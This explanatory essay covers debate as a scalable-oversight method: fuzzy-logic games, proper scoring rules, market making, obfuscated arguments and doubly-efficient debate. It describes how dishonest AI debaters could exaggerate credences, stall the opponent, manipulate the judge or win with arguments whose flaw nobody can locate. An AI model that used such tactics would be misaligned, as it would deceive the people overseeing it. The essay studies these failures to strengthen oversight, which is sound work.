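The attacker always picks the less true part of an "and", and the defender always picks the truer part of an "or". If "and" means the minimum and "or" means the maximum, the players therefore calculate the statement's degree of truth by trying to win. The judge still examines a single leaf, and neither rule shrinks an error on the way down. But the judge now has to state a degree of truth instead of saying yes or no.

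This game can't properly express the steps of the sorites paradox. The closest it comes to "if A, then B" is "not A, or B". For "if man 500 is bald, so is man 501", "not A" has degree 0.5 and "B" has degree 0.499. The whole statement takes the larger value, so a step that looks almost true is only half true. Even "if man 500 is bald, then man 500 is bald" is only true to degree 0.5. Fermüller considered a broad family of extra rules in which one player narrows the options and the other chooses among them, possibly with the players swapping roles. None of these rules could express anything beyond combinations of minimum, maximum and "not".

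### Giles's game

In the 1970s, the mathematical physicist Robin Giles devised a game that does capture Łukasiewicz logic. He wanted to describe reasoning in physics, where repeating an experiment can give a different result. According to *Re-visiting Giles's Game* (Fermüller, 2022), Giles later promoted the game as a way to give "tangible meaning" to fuzzy logic, the study of degrees of truth.

In Giles's game, each simple claim has an experiment that can succeed or fail, and a player who asserts the claim pays the opponent 1 euro if the experiment fails. For the claim that a man is bald, the experiment might be to show him to a random passer-by and ask whether he is bald. If 40% of passers-by say no, asserting this costs 0.40 euros on average. This expected cost is the claim's risk, and the claim's degree of truth is 1 minus the risk, here 0.6. A player who asserts the same claim twice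 faces two separate experiments.

The players first break complex claims into simple ones, following rules that are the same for both players. Fermüller and Metcalfe set out these rules in *Giles's Game and the Proof Theory of Łukasiewicz Logic*.

| Alice asserts | If Bob attacks |
|---|---|
| If A, then B | Bob asserts A, and Alice has to assert B |
| A or B | Alice asserts one of them, and she chooses which |
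| A and B (weak) | Alice asserts one of them, and Bob chooses which |
| A and B (strong) | Alice asserts both, or pays 1 euro instead |
| Not A | Bob asserts A, and Alice pays 1 euro |

A player may attack each claim once or leave it alone. When only simple claims remain, the players add up the risks on each side, and Alice wins if her total is no greater than Bob's. The actual results of the experiments don't matter. If both players have asserted only that man 500 is bald, their risks are equal and Alice wins, even though one passer-by might agree with Bob's claim and another might disagree with hers.

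The option to pay 1 euro follows from what Giles called limited liability, the principle that no single assertion should put more than 1 euro at risk. Without that option, a player who asserted "A and B" could lose 2 euros if both parts were false.

Suppose Alice asserts one step of the sorites paradox, "if man 500 is bald, so is man 501". Bob attacks by asserting that man 500 is bald, which has a risk of 0.500. Alice must then assert that man 501 is bald, which has a risk of 0.501. Her expected loss is 0.001 euros, so the step has a degree of truth of 0.999. If man 501 had less hair than man 500, Bob would do better not to attack, and Alice would lose nothing. Her expected loss is therefore *v*(A) − *v*(B) or zero, whichever is larger. Subtracting it from 1 gives Łukasiewicz's formula for "if A, then B".

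The same match holds for every statement in the logic. Fermüller and Metcalfe work backwards from the final positions to show that a statement whose degree of truth is 1 − *x* costs its defender *x* euros if both sides play well. The order in which the players attack the claims makes no difference.

Suppose that Alice asserts all thousand steps and Bob attacks every one. Bob then claims that each of men 0 to 999 is bald, and Alice claims the same of men 1 to 1,000. Their claims about men 1 to 999 are identical, so those risks cancel. That leaves Bob's claim about man 0, which has no risk, and Alice's claim about man 1,000, which is certain to cost her 1 euro. The argument as a whole fails, although no step cost more than a tenth of a cent.

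If Alice had joined the steps with the weak "and", Bob could have attacked only one of them, and she would have lost 0.001 euros. An ordinary debate works like this, because the opponent follows one path to one leaf. In Giles's game, the players can argue over graded truth because the final position contains two thousand simple claims that are counted together. The judge therefore can't decide by checking a single leaf. In the sorites paradox most of the claims cancel, but the contractor's million invoices are all different, and an auditor would have to add up every one.

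A degree of truth in this game isn't a credence, even though the experiments have probabilities. Fermüller illustrates the difference with an experiment that succeeds 80% of the time. Any single run either succeeds or doesn't, so the probability of "it succeeds or it doesn't" is 1. In Giles's game, a player who asserts the same sentence has to choose one half, and the better choice still carries a risk of 0.2, so the degree of truth is 0.8. It is below 1 because the two halves refer to separate runs.

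Many people would say that "he is bald or he isn't" is completely true even of a borderline man. On the theory of supervaluation, it is, because a vague statement is true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. For any particular line, exactly one step of the sorites argument is false, but which step depends on the line. A debate could use this idea by fixing a line in advance, which makes the answers binary, and then repeating the debate with other lines. Fermüller (2009) argues in *Revisiting Giles's game* that supervaluation and logics with degrees of truth fit into a common framework.

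### Keeping a single leaf

Logicians have also looked for ways to avoid the growing number of claims in Giles's game. Fermüller's *Semantic Games with Backtracking for T-norm Based Fuzzy Logics* has the players consider one statement at a time and keep a list of others to return to. This is tidier, but the players may still visit many leaves.

*Towards evaluation games for fuzzy logics* (Cintula and Majer, 2009) describes a game that still ends at a single leaf. In Fermüller's version, each statement has a number, and Alice claims that the statement is at least that true. Suppose she claims that "A and B", with the strong "and", is at least 0.7 true. She then has to divide the shortfall of 0.3 between the parts, for example by claiming that A is at least 0.9 true and B at least 0.8. Bob chooses one of these claims, and at the leaf the judge answers yes or no to whether the statement there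 is at least as true as its number.

However, the judge may need to be very precise. If Alice claims that the thousand sorites steps are together at least 0.5 true, she can claim that each step falls short of full truth by at most 0.0005. Each step really falls short by 0.001, so her claim is wrong by 0.0005 whichever step Bob chooses. But she can split that error between the two men in the step, so that her last claim is wrong by only 0.00025. For men near the middle of the row, a judge would have to poll roughly 16 million passers-by for that error to be twice the typical random error.

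Fermüller's own solution uses chance. If Alice asserts "A and B" with the strong "and", she may pay 1 euro at once. Otherwise, a coin toss decides which part she has to defend, at double the stakes. Her expected loss is then twice the average of the two shortfalls, which is their sum, so judging one leaf gives the right result on average. For a thousand steps, the stakes would have to be about a thousand times as high, so if the judge misjudged the chosen step by 0.001, Alice's loss would be wrong by a euro.

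## Rewarding debaters who answer with probabilities

Honest debaters sometimes have to answer with a credence because they are unsure of a subclaim. But a judge who simply awards the win to whoever gave the better answer rewards debaters for exaggerating their credences.

In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, the dishonest debater's figure counts as the better answer because it is closer to certainty. This happens 98% of the time, so a system trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

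The honest debater could respond by giving an even higher probability. When a claim is more likely true than false, the debater who gives the higher probability will usually win, so both will end up saying 100%. They will say this whether the claim has a 60% or a 98% chance of being true, so the judge can't learn from their credences how likely it is.

Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes earlier research that found that forecasters who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. A single large prize for the winner encourages this.

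### Proper scoring rules

Barnes and Christiano's solution is to score the probabilities and train debaters to maximise their average score instead of their chance of winning. If a debater gives a claim probability *q*, their logarithmic score is ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. The score is never above zero, and is closest to zero when the debater gave a high probability to the correct answer. Each debater's payoff is their own score minus the opponent's, so the game is still zero-sum.

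| | Claim is true (98% of the time) | Claim is false (2% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Score for saying 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |
| Exaggerator's payoff | +0.020 | −5.298 | −0.086 |

The exaggerator still does better 98% of the time, but only by 0.02. One claim in fifty is false, and each false claim loses them as much as they gain from about 264 true ones.

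A scoring rule is proper if people get their highest expected score by stating their real credence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other answer does equally well. The logarithmic score, which the course notes *Scoring Rules* credit to Good, is strictly proper. To prove this for a yes-or-no claim, suppose a debater's real credence is *p* and they state *q*. Their expected score is

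*S*(*q*) = *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this function is

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The denominator is positive for any *q* between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as *p* − *q*. Raising *q* therefore increases the expected score until *q* reaches *p*, and lowers it after that. The only maximum is at *q* = *p*. Any other answer costs the debater an average of

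*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For *p* = 0.98 and *q* = 0.9999, it is the 0.086 in the table. Subtracting the opponent's score doesn't change the best answer, as long as a debater can't influence what the opponent says.

Some rules look reasonable but are not proper. Suppose a debater who answers with probability *q* receives *q* points if the claim is true and 1 − *q* if it is false. Someone who is 98% sure the claim is true expects 0.961 points for answering 98%, but 0.98 for answering 100%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a rule that wasn't proper.

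Proper rules also differ in how heavily they punish exaggeration. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. Saying 99.99% when the true probability is 98% raises the average penalty by only 0.0004. That may be too small to deter exaggeration in a debate about a long argument. If a hundred independent steps each have a 98% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 13% chance, but claiming 99.99% for each step would imply a 99% chance.

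Under the logarithmic score, a debater who says 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points. Capping the loss on any claim at 5 points would prevent this, but it can again reward exaggeration. A debater who is 99% sure would lose 0.056 points on average by saying 99%, and only 0.050 by saying 100%. Forbidding answers above, say, 99.9% or below 0.1% is safer than capping the loss.

### When nobody learns the outcome

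Scoring a credence requires finding out whether the claim was true. A load test can show whether the bridge holds, but many subclaims have no such test. If the debaters disagree about why an earlier bridge collapsed, the judge's later verdict may be the only basis for a score.

When the judge's verdict decides the score, a proper scoring rule rewards debaters for predicting the verdict. Suppose a claim is false but convincing, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. The answer that scores best on average is then 80%. A debater who knows the claim is almost certainly false and answers 5% scores about 1.9 points less on average.

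This matters less if the judge is usually right, since predicting the verdict is then nearly the same as predicting the truth. But the scoring rule doesn't make the judge right, and it may make things worse. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a debater who has given a claim a 95% chance can try to talk the judge into accepting it.

Experimenters can instead score the judge's credence. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes comparing the score of an agent that argues for the true answer with the score of one that argues for a false answer. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the truthful agent's logarithmic score is higher by ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. This difference measures how much a form of debate favours the truth, but experimenters can calculate it only for questions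 whose answers they already know.

### Small errors and noisy rewards

Even when debaters learn every outcome, the penalty for a slightly wrong credence is small compared with the random variation in the payoff. In the table below, the typical variation is the standard deviation of the payoff on a single claim. The last column gives roughly how many independent claims the debaters must settle before the average loss is twice the typical random error.

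| Right credence | Stated credence | Average loss | Typical variation | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.99% | 0.086 | 0.74 | 300 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.028 | 0.25 | 310 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.0064 | 0.12 | 1,300 |
| 70% | 71% | 0.00024 | 0.022 | 33,000 |

Halving a small error roughly quarters the average loss but only halves the variation, so detecting the smaller error takes about four times as many claims. An AI system may go through enough debates in training to learn from such weak signals, but each debate that ends at a single leaf gives it only one outcome.

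The designers must also add up the scores from many claims before declaring a winner. If they declare a winner after each claim, the exaggerator still wins 98% of the time. If they first add up the scores for a hundred independent claims, the honest debater wins about 87% of the time, because a single false claim is enough to put the exaggerator behind.

### Claims that depend on each other

A debater can state the right credence for every subclaim and still leave out how the subclaims are related. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that two claims, A and B, together show that the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater has other good reasons for that answer, so they know that A and B can't both be true. But they don't know which is false, so they give each a 50% chance of being true.

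If exactly one of claims A and B is false and the debater can't tell which, a credence of 50% in each is reasonable. But a judge who treats the claims as independent will multiply the two credences and conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero.

Barnes and Christiano fix this by making the answers conditional. When one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters must answer each question on the assumption that the asker's earlier answers were right. The honest debater can now say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true, B has no chance. The probability that both are true is then

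P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.5 × 0 = 0.

The same method works for longer arguments. Suppose exactly one of ten steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Taken separately, each step has a 90% chance of being right, and multiplying these chances gives 35% for the whole argument. With conditional answers, the honest debater gives the first step a chance of 9/10, the second 8/9, the third 7/8, and so on. The ninth step gets 1/2 and the tenth gets 0, because if the first nine are all right, the tenth must be wrong.

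The logarithmic score suits conditional answers because the logarithms of P(A) and P(B given A) add up to the logarithm of P(A and B). Scoring the answers one at a time therefore gives the same total as scoring the combination.

However, the honest debater still can't say where the mistake is. A judge who examines the tenth step will find nothing wrong with it nine times out of ten. In those cases one of the earlier steps is false, so the honest debater's answer rests on a false assumption and can't be scored. Prover-estimator debate also handles dependence between subclaims by having one player give a joint distribution over them.

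### A model with answers between 0 and 1

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, studies a debate whose payoffs depend on the judge's final belief, so nobody needs to learn the outcome. In their model, a world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function *f* that assigns each world *w* a correct answer *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. This covers questions about whether a claim is true, how likely it is and to what degree it is true. The error of an answer *a* is |*f*(*w*) − *a*|.

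Both debaters can see the whole world. They choose their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time, and a random draw decides who argues first. They then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the right probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly. At the end, the judge's estimate *m* is the average value of *f* over the worlds that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. The first debater receives

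|*m* − *a*₂| − |*m* − *a*₁|,

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If Alice says 0.6, Bob says 0.8 and the judge ends at 0.65, Alice is off by 0.05 and Bob by 0.15, so Alice gains 0.10 and Bob loses 0.10.

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's estimate, and the other tries to lower it. Whoever argues second has an advantage, because they can react to everything the opponent reveals. The judge's final estimate is therefore *m*₁ if the debater with the higher answer goes first, and *m*₂, which is at least as high, if that debater goes second. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those from *m*₁ to *m*₂. Debaters therefore do best by predicting the judge's final estimate, so they answer truthfully only if that estimate is correct.

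This always happens if the answer depends on no more than *N* features, because either debater can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the error on some questions is 1, the largest possible.

For example, suppose the question is whether all of a plant's 20 valves are open, and each is equally likely to be open or closed. All 20 are open, so the correct answer is 1. In a 15-round debate, the honest debater can show the judge 15 open valves, while the opponent talks about other things. The judge still doesn't know about the other five, and so estimates the probability that all 20 are open as 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. The answer that earns the most reward is therefore 0.03.

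Some questions, such as whether the number of open valves is odd, also leave the judge undecided until the end. The judge's estimate stays at 0.5 until the last valve is revealed, since that valve could change the answer. Both debaters should therefore answer 0.5, even though the correct answer is 0 or 1. If the judge instead expects nearly every valve to be closed, each open valve that is revealed reverses the judge's opinion, so the debater who speaks last wins.

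A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's time. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that seems to ruin the honest answer. Each time this happens, the honest debater has to use a round to reveal an equally unlikely fix, or *k* rounds if the fix takes that long to explain.

These failures suggest testing a debate by swapping the order in which the debaters argue. If their payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably not finding the truth. When *m*₁ and *m*₂ differ by δ, the worst error under best play is at least δ/2, because the truth can't be closer than that to both.

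But the model leaves out the main advantage of splitting up a question. In an ordinary debate, Alice could claim that all 20 valves are open, and Bob would have to name a closed one. Debaters in this model can only reveal features, so Alice can't make that claim and Bob never has to name a closed valve. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limit and think broader claims and rules that hold debaters to them are probably critical to debate's success. The valve results are therefore better evidence about debates in which each side lists facts than about debates with recursion.

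The model gives better results when the facts are independent evidence about a yes-or-no claim. A debater then answers with a probability that the claim is true. A fact's strength is the logarithm of how many times more likely the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false. The judge starts with the logarithm of the claim's odds and adds the strength of each fact. Each debater uses their strongest facts, and speaking order makes no difference, so there is only one best answer.

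That answer can still be wrong if time runs out. Suppose the judge starts at 50%. Alice has four facts for the claim, with strengths of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and Bob has two facts against it, with strengths of 2 and 1. After two rounds each side has used 3 units of evidence, so the judge is still at 50%. Alice has 2 units left and Bob has none, so two more rounds would bring the judge to 88%, the correct probability given all the evidence.

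The judge can limit this kind of error if the debaters present their strongest facts first. If a debater's latest fact has a strength of 0.2 and five rounds remain, they can add at most 1 more unit. Once the losing debater can no longer move the judge past the midpoint between the two answers, the judge can stop the debate without changing who wins.

Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, describes an odder way to help the side with more evidence. A politician listens to two economists, who each support their advice with examples from other countries, and announces a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters is irrelevant to economics, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies. Similarly, Alice's four facts would give her an advantage over Bob's two, although the rule doesn't depend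 on how strong the facts are.

Debaters also don't need to reveal everything if the details matter less and less. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one more binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answer can vary by at most *L* overall, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^√*N*, with √*N* rounded down. For *L* = 1, this bound is 1/32 after 25 rounds and about 0.001 after 100.

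### Predicting where the judge will end up

If the best answer is a prediction of the judge's final belief, a system could learn to make that prediction directly. Evan Hubinger proposed this in *AI safety via market making* (2020). In his scheme, one AI system predicts a human judge's final belief and a second argues.

For a yes-or-no question, the predictor first states the probability that it expects the judge to give at the end. The second system, the adversary, then writes an argument to move the prediction as far as possible in either direction. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new prediction. They repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing, and the judge then reads the arguments and states a final credence, *p*\*. For each prediction *q*, the predictor receives

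*p*\* ln *q* + (1 − *p*\*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is the expected logarithmic score with *p*\* in place of *p*, so the same proof shows that the best prediction is *p*\*. The adversary's reward is how far the prediction moves. If an argument about cracked steel lowers the predicted credence that a bridge will hold from 0.7 to 0.4, the adversary earns 0.3.

A good predictor should learn to account for arguments before anyone makes them. If it can predict that someone will mention the cracks and that nobody has a good reply, it can output 0.4 from the beginning. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which predicts for users what the judge would think after hearing every argument. The scheme is named after a prediction market, where the price would stop moving once traders had used every argument that could change it.

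The scheme can also handle questions that don't have yes-or-no answers, because the predictor can give a probability to every answer the judge might write. Hubinger thought this could improve on debate, in which the judge hears only the arguments for two positions.

Both systems must care only about their reward for the current step. Otherwise, the adversary could get more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces. Paul Christiano had rejected an earlier scheme for this reason, one that rewarded a liar for changing the listener's mind. Hubinger thought it might be easier to check that a system doesn't plan beyond one step than that it doesn't plan beyond one debate.

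The most serious objection to market making is that the judge must reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. In a debate, the judge can accept a claim that the opponent didn't challenge. The adversary in market making has no opponent, so the judge has no reason to accept a claim they can't check.

A commenter on the proposal illustrated this with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time, an example Demski later borrowed. To find the sum of 1,024 numbers, two debaters can halve the list ten times and let the judge check one small sum. With market making, the judge would have to see about a thousand additions. The commenter compared market making to the complexity class NP, which contains problems with evidence that the judge can check, and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

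Hubinger replied that the adversary could tell the judge the predictor's own answers for the two halves of the list, 50 and 41, and the judge would only need to add them. If the predictor has already learned to answer correctly for shorter lists, it will learn to do so for longer ones.

The commenter objected that the judge would then be trusting answers they can't check. The predictor might wrongly output 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2, and the adversary could use each mistake to support the other. Arguments can't be circular like this if every claim rests on simpler ones, as with sums, but for many questions it isn't clear which claims are simpler. Hubinger accepted that people would have to split problems into smaller ones, and noted that other schemes for training AI systems have the same requirement.

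The predictions may also never settle. Suppose the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and the judge counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the adversary reveals one coin at random each time, the predictor can't know which coin is next, and its estimate moves by about half a head at every step. The adversary keeps earning rewards, but would earn nothing once the predictor learned to give the right total immediately. Hubinger answered that an adversary that considers how its habits affect the predictor is planning too far ahead. The commenter then asked how to train an adversary not to do this.

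Even if the predictions settle, the judge may have stopped changing their mind without being right. One commenter imagined an argument so manipulative that the judge refuses to read any others. Another asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had used the scheme to ask whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still disagree about after centuries of argument.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version in which one language model played both the predictor and the adversary, with no human judge and no training. The model made up to ten predictions, stopping early if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. On five sets of questions, accuracy rose from the first answer to the final one by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The average change ranged from a fall of 1 point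 to a gain of 2.7 for OpenAI's GPT models, and from a fall of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for Meta's Llama models.

These gains suggest that some models answer better after considering arguments against their first answer. They don't bear on the objection about sums, because the model judged each question as a whole and didn't build on claims it couldn't check. Gho and colleagues also assumed that the adversary argued in good faith. They measured how often the final answers were right, not how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes.

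## When neither debater can find the false part

If a conclusion is false and the composition rule is sound, at least one subclaim must be false. To win, the honest debater has to know which one. Debaters in the mathematical model are assumed to know this because they have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power and sometimes have to guess, like the debater who knew that the total for a long list was wrong but not which half was overcounted.

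An argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that it contains a false step but neither can locate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent can then do no better than guess at random. This can happen even when every step has a clear yes-or-no answer.

### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Nobody has published those primes, but anyone with a computer can show in well under a second that RSA-2048 is not prime. One simple test uses the fact that if *p* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13.

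Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. They divide the smaller numbers into 1,000 ranges and claim that no range contains a prime factor. RSA-2048 has only two prime factors, so at least 998 of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but has to identify which. A debater who could always do this could also factor RSA-2048, by repeatedly halving a range that contains a factor and choosing a half that still contains one. After about 2,000 correct choices, only one of the secret primes would remain.

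The dishonest debater therefore makes the argument with almost no work, while the honest debater has to solve a very hard problem to refute it. If the honest debater guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide RSA-2048. The judge will check that number, find that the dishonest debater was right about it, and declare them the winner. The honest debater could instead check every range, but as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, recursion would then save no work.

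### The same objection to a sound argument

The honest debater can still say, "One of these claims is false, but I don't know which." This is true, but the dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. For example, to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, the honest debater has to prove that the primality test works. The dishonest debater replies that the proof must contain a mistake, though they can't say where.

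The judge needs a rule for these cases. Under the OpenAI rules of late 2019, as Barnes and colleagues describe them, the judge accepts an argument if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. The dishonest debater wins with the 1,000 ranges under this rule. If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent says is flawed, the dishonest debater can defeat the proof and every other long argument.

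In this example, the judge may be able to treat the opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence that the proof is correct. The proof is fairly short, so a capable opponent would probably have found a mistake if there were one. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect debate to fail on this particular example, for much the same reason. Failing to find a factor of a 617-digit number is much weaker evidence that there isn't one. But the honest debater has to convince the judge that a flaw in the proof would have been easy to find. They may know this only from experience with many similar problems, which they can't pass on in a debate. They may also be wrong, since mathematicians have sometimes believed flawed proofs for years.

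### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in 2020 while testing debate on physics questions. The debaters knew more physics than the judges, much as a future AI system might know more than the people supervising it. Judges recruited online often paid too little attention, so the researchers accepted only those who answered five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to ensure that the debate questions would be hard for them.

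The structured rules and cross-examination had fixed several earlier problems, but dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every claim, and even at the first few splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

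In each case, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, and the other says a flaw is too likely. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument isn't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion, but an honest expert's argument may not be either, because experts often rely on shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson can't check and have to construct a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and can fail because of a mistake in any one of many steps, but the same was true of the honest arguments. The researchers had written out less than half of each of two honest arguments,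 and each already had about 30 claims.

One commenter suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicions might be hard to justify to a judge. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

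The evidence for this is fairly informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates show that the problem can arise in ordinary language as well as in cryptography, but they don't show how often a trained AI system would win this way.

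### Why the honest answer becomes a credence

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false, but neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater accepts every step, they have to accept the false conclusion. If they call one step false, they will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The accurate answer is that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. So even in an argument made entirely of yes-or-no claims, an honest debater may have to answer with credences.

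With a proper scoring rule, a debater who is honest in this way scores better on average but rarely wins an individual debate. A dishonest debater who claims near certainty in every step will score slightly better than the honest one on 999 steps out of 1,000.

Now suppose the argument is sound and the dishonest debater gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. This debater will also score slightly worse on any step the judge checks. The two debates look exactly the same unless the judge happens to reach the false step of the obfuscated argument.

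The judge also has to be very sure of the claim at the leaf. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, the logarithmic score favours the honest debater only if the judge is more than 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be this confident.

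### What random checks can find

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. It must be either small enough for random checks to find a single false step, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps are false. The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step argument a judge must check for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

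| False steps | Steps to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | About 260 |
| 100 | 29 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robust argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. That is at least a quarter of the list, so an opponent who picks a paper from it at random has at least a 25% chance of catching her. But if Alice lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single false entry is enough to change the result, and the opponent's chance may be only 2%.

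These chances multiply when an argument has several levels. With five levels of two-thirds majorities, a random path has at least a one in 1,024 chance of reaching a false leaf. If each claim in those five levels instead depends on 99 subclaims that must all be true, the chance can be as low as one in 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer checks, counting both the opponent's and the judge's, if the only way to learn a judge's verdict is to ask for it.

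Checking a computation can take very few answers from the judge if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of its answers would not change the result. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no honest debater but works only on such computations. An AI system fixes its answers to all the small questions in a computation, and the checker samples some of them. The checker returns the system to a saved state before each question, so the system can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In an experiment with a simple image classifier as the judge, the checker typically needed only about 76 of the judge's answers, even for a computation that used 67 million.

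Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't rest on arguments this small or robust. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. In complexity terms, they thought that debaters with realistic computing power could establish only conclusions in the class MA, rather than the much larger PSPACE or NEXP. For problems in MA, one player can write out the full evidence for a "yes", and a fast judge can check it using random choices.

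### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They assume the debaters can predict the human verdict on every step, so Bob can find a false step by reading through the argument.

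The trick with RSA-2048 no longer works, because "there is no prime factor in this range" is too large a claim to be a single step. The dishonest debater would have to write out a search of the whole range, which would take far too long.

The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than *T*. The number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

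For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice finds the relevant studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and combines the results, explaining each decision. If Bob thinks she was wrong to leave out one study, the judge only has to look at that decision.

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so another version of the protocol allows graded answers at each step. Alice might say that 75% of people would call the study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her figure. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the answer for that step is drawn at random, with a 75% chance of "flawed", and the debate continues.

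Small errors in these shares could add up over a long argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit *K*, the factor by which the whole argument can magnify the largest error. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*². This works well for the average of many people's answers, but not for whether an odd number of them say yes, because tiny errors in the shares can make that answer almost random. Even for *K* = 1, the proof requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary.

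The main drawback is that someone has to write out the full argument. An AI system might solve a problem in 10,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, but justifying each shortcut to a person might take another 10,000 steps, so the full argument would have 100 million. With recursion, Alice would write only her own 10,000 steps and then the 10,000 behind the one Bob disputes. But if neither debater can tell which shortcut gave a false answer, Bob has to guess again.

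The debaters' work grows quickly with each added level. If each claim has ten subclaims and there are nine levels, the full argument has a billion leaves. The judge still checks only one, but the debaters need enough time to go through them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice in their 2025 paper. An AI system that wrote a large software change would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

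*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores keeping recursion by testing whether Alice could know what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. If she says there is no factor in a range where he knows there is one, he has caught her in a false claim. If she says she can't tell, she has given the judge a reason to doubt her claims about RSA-2048.

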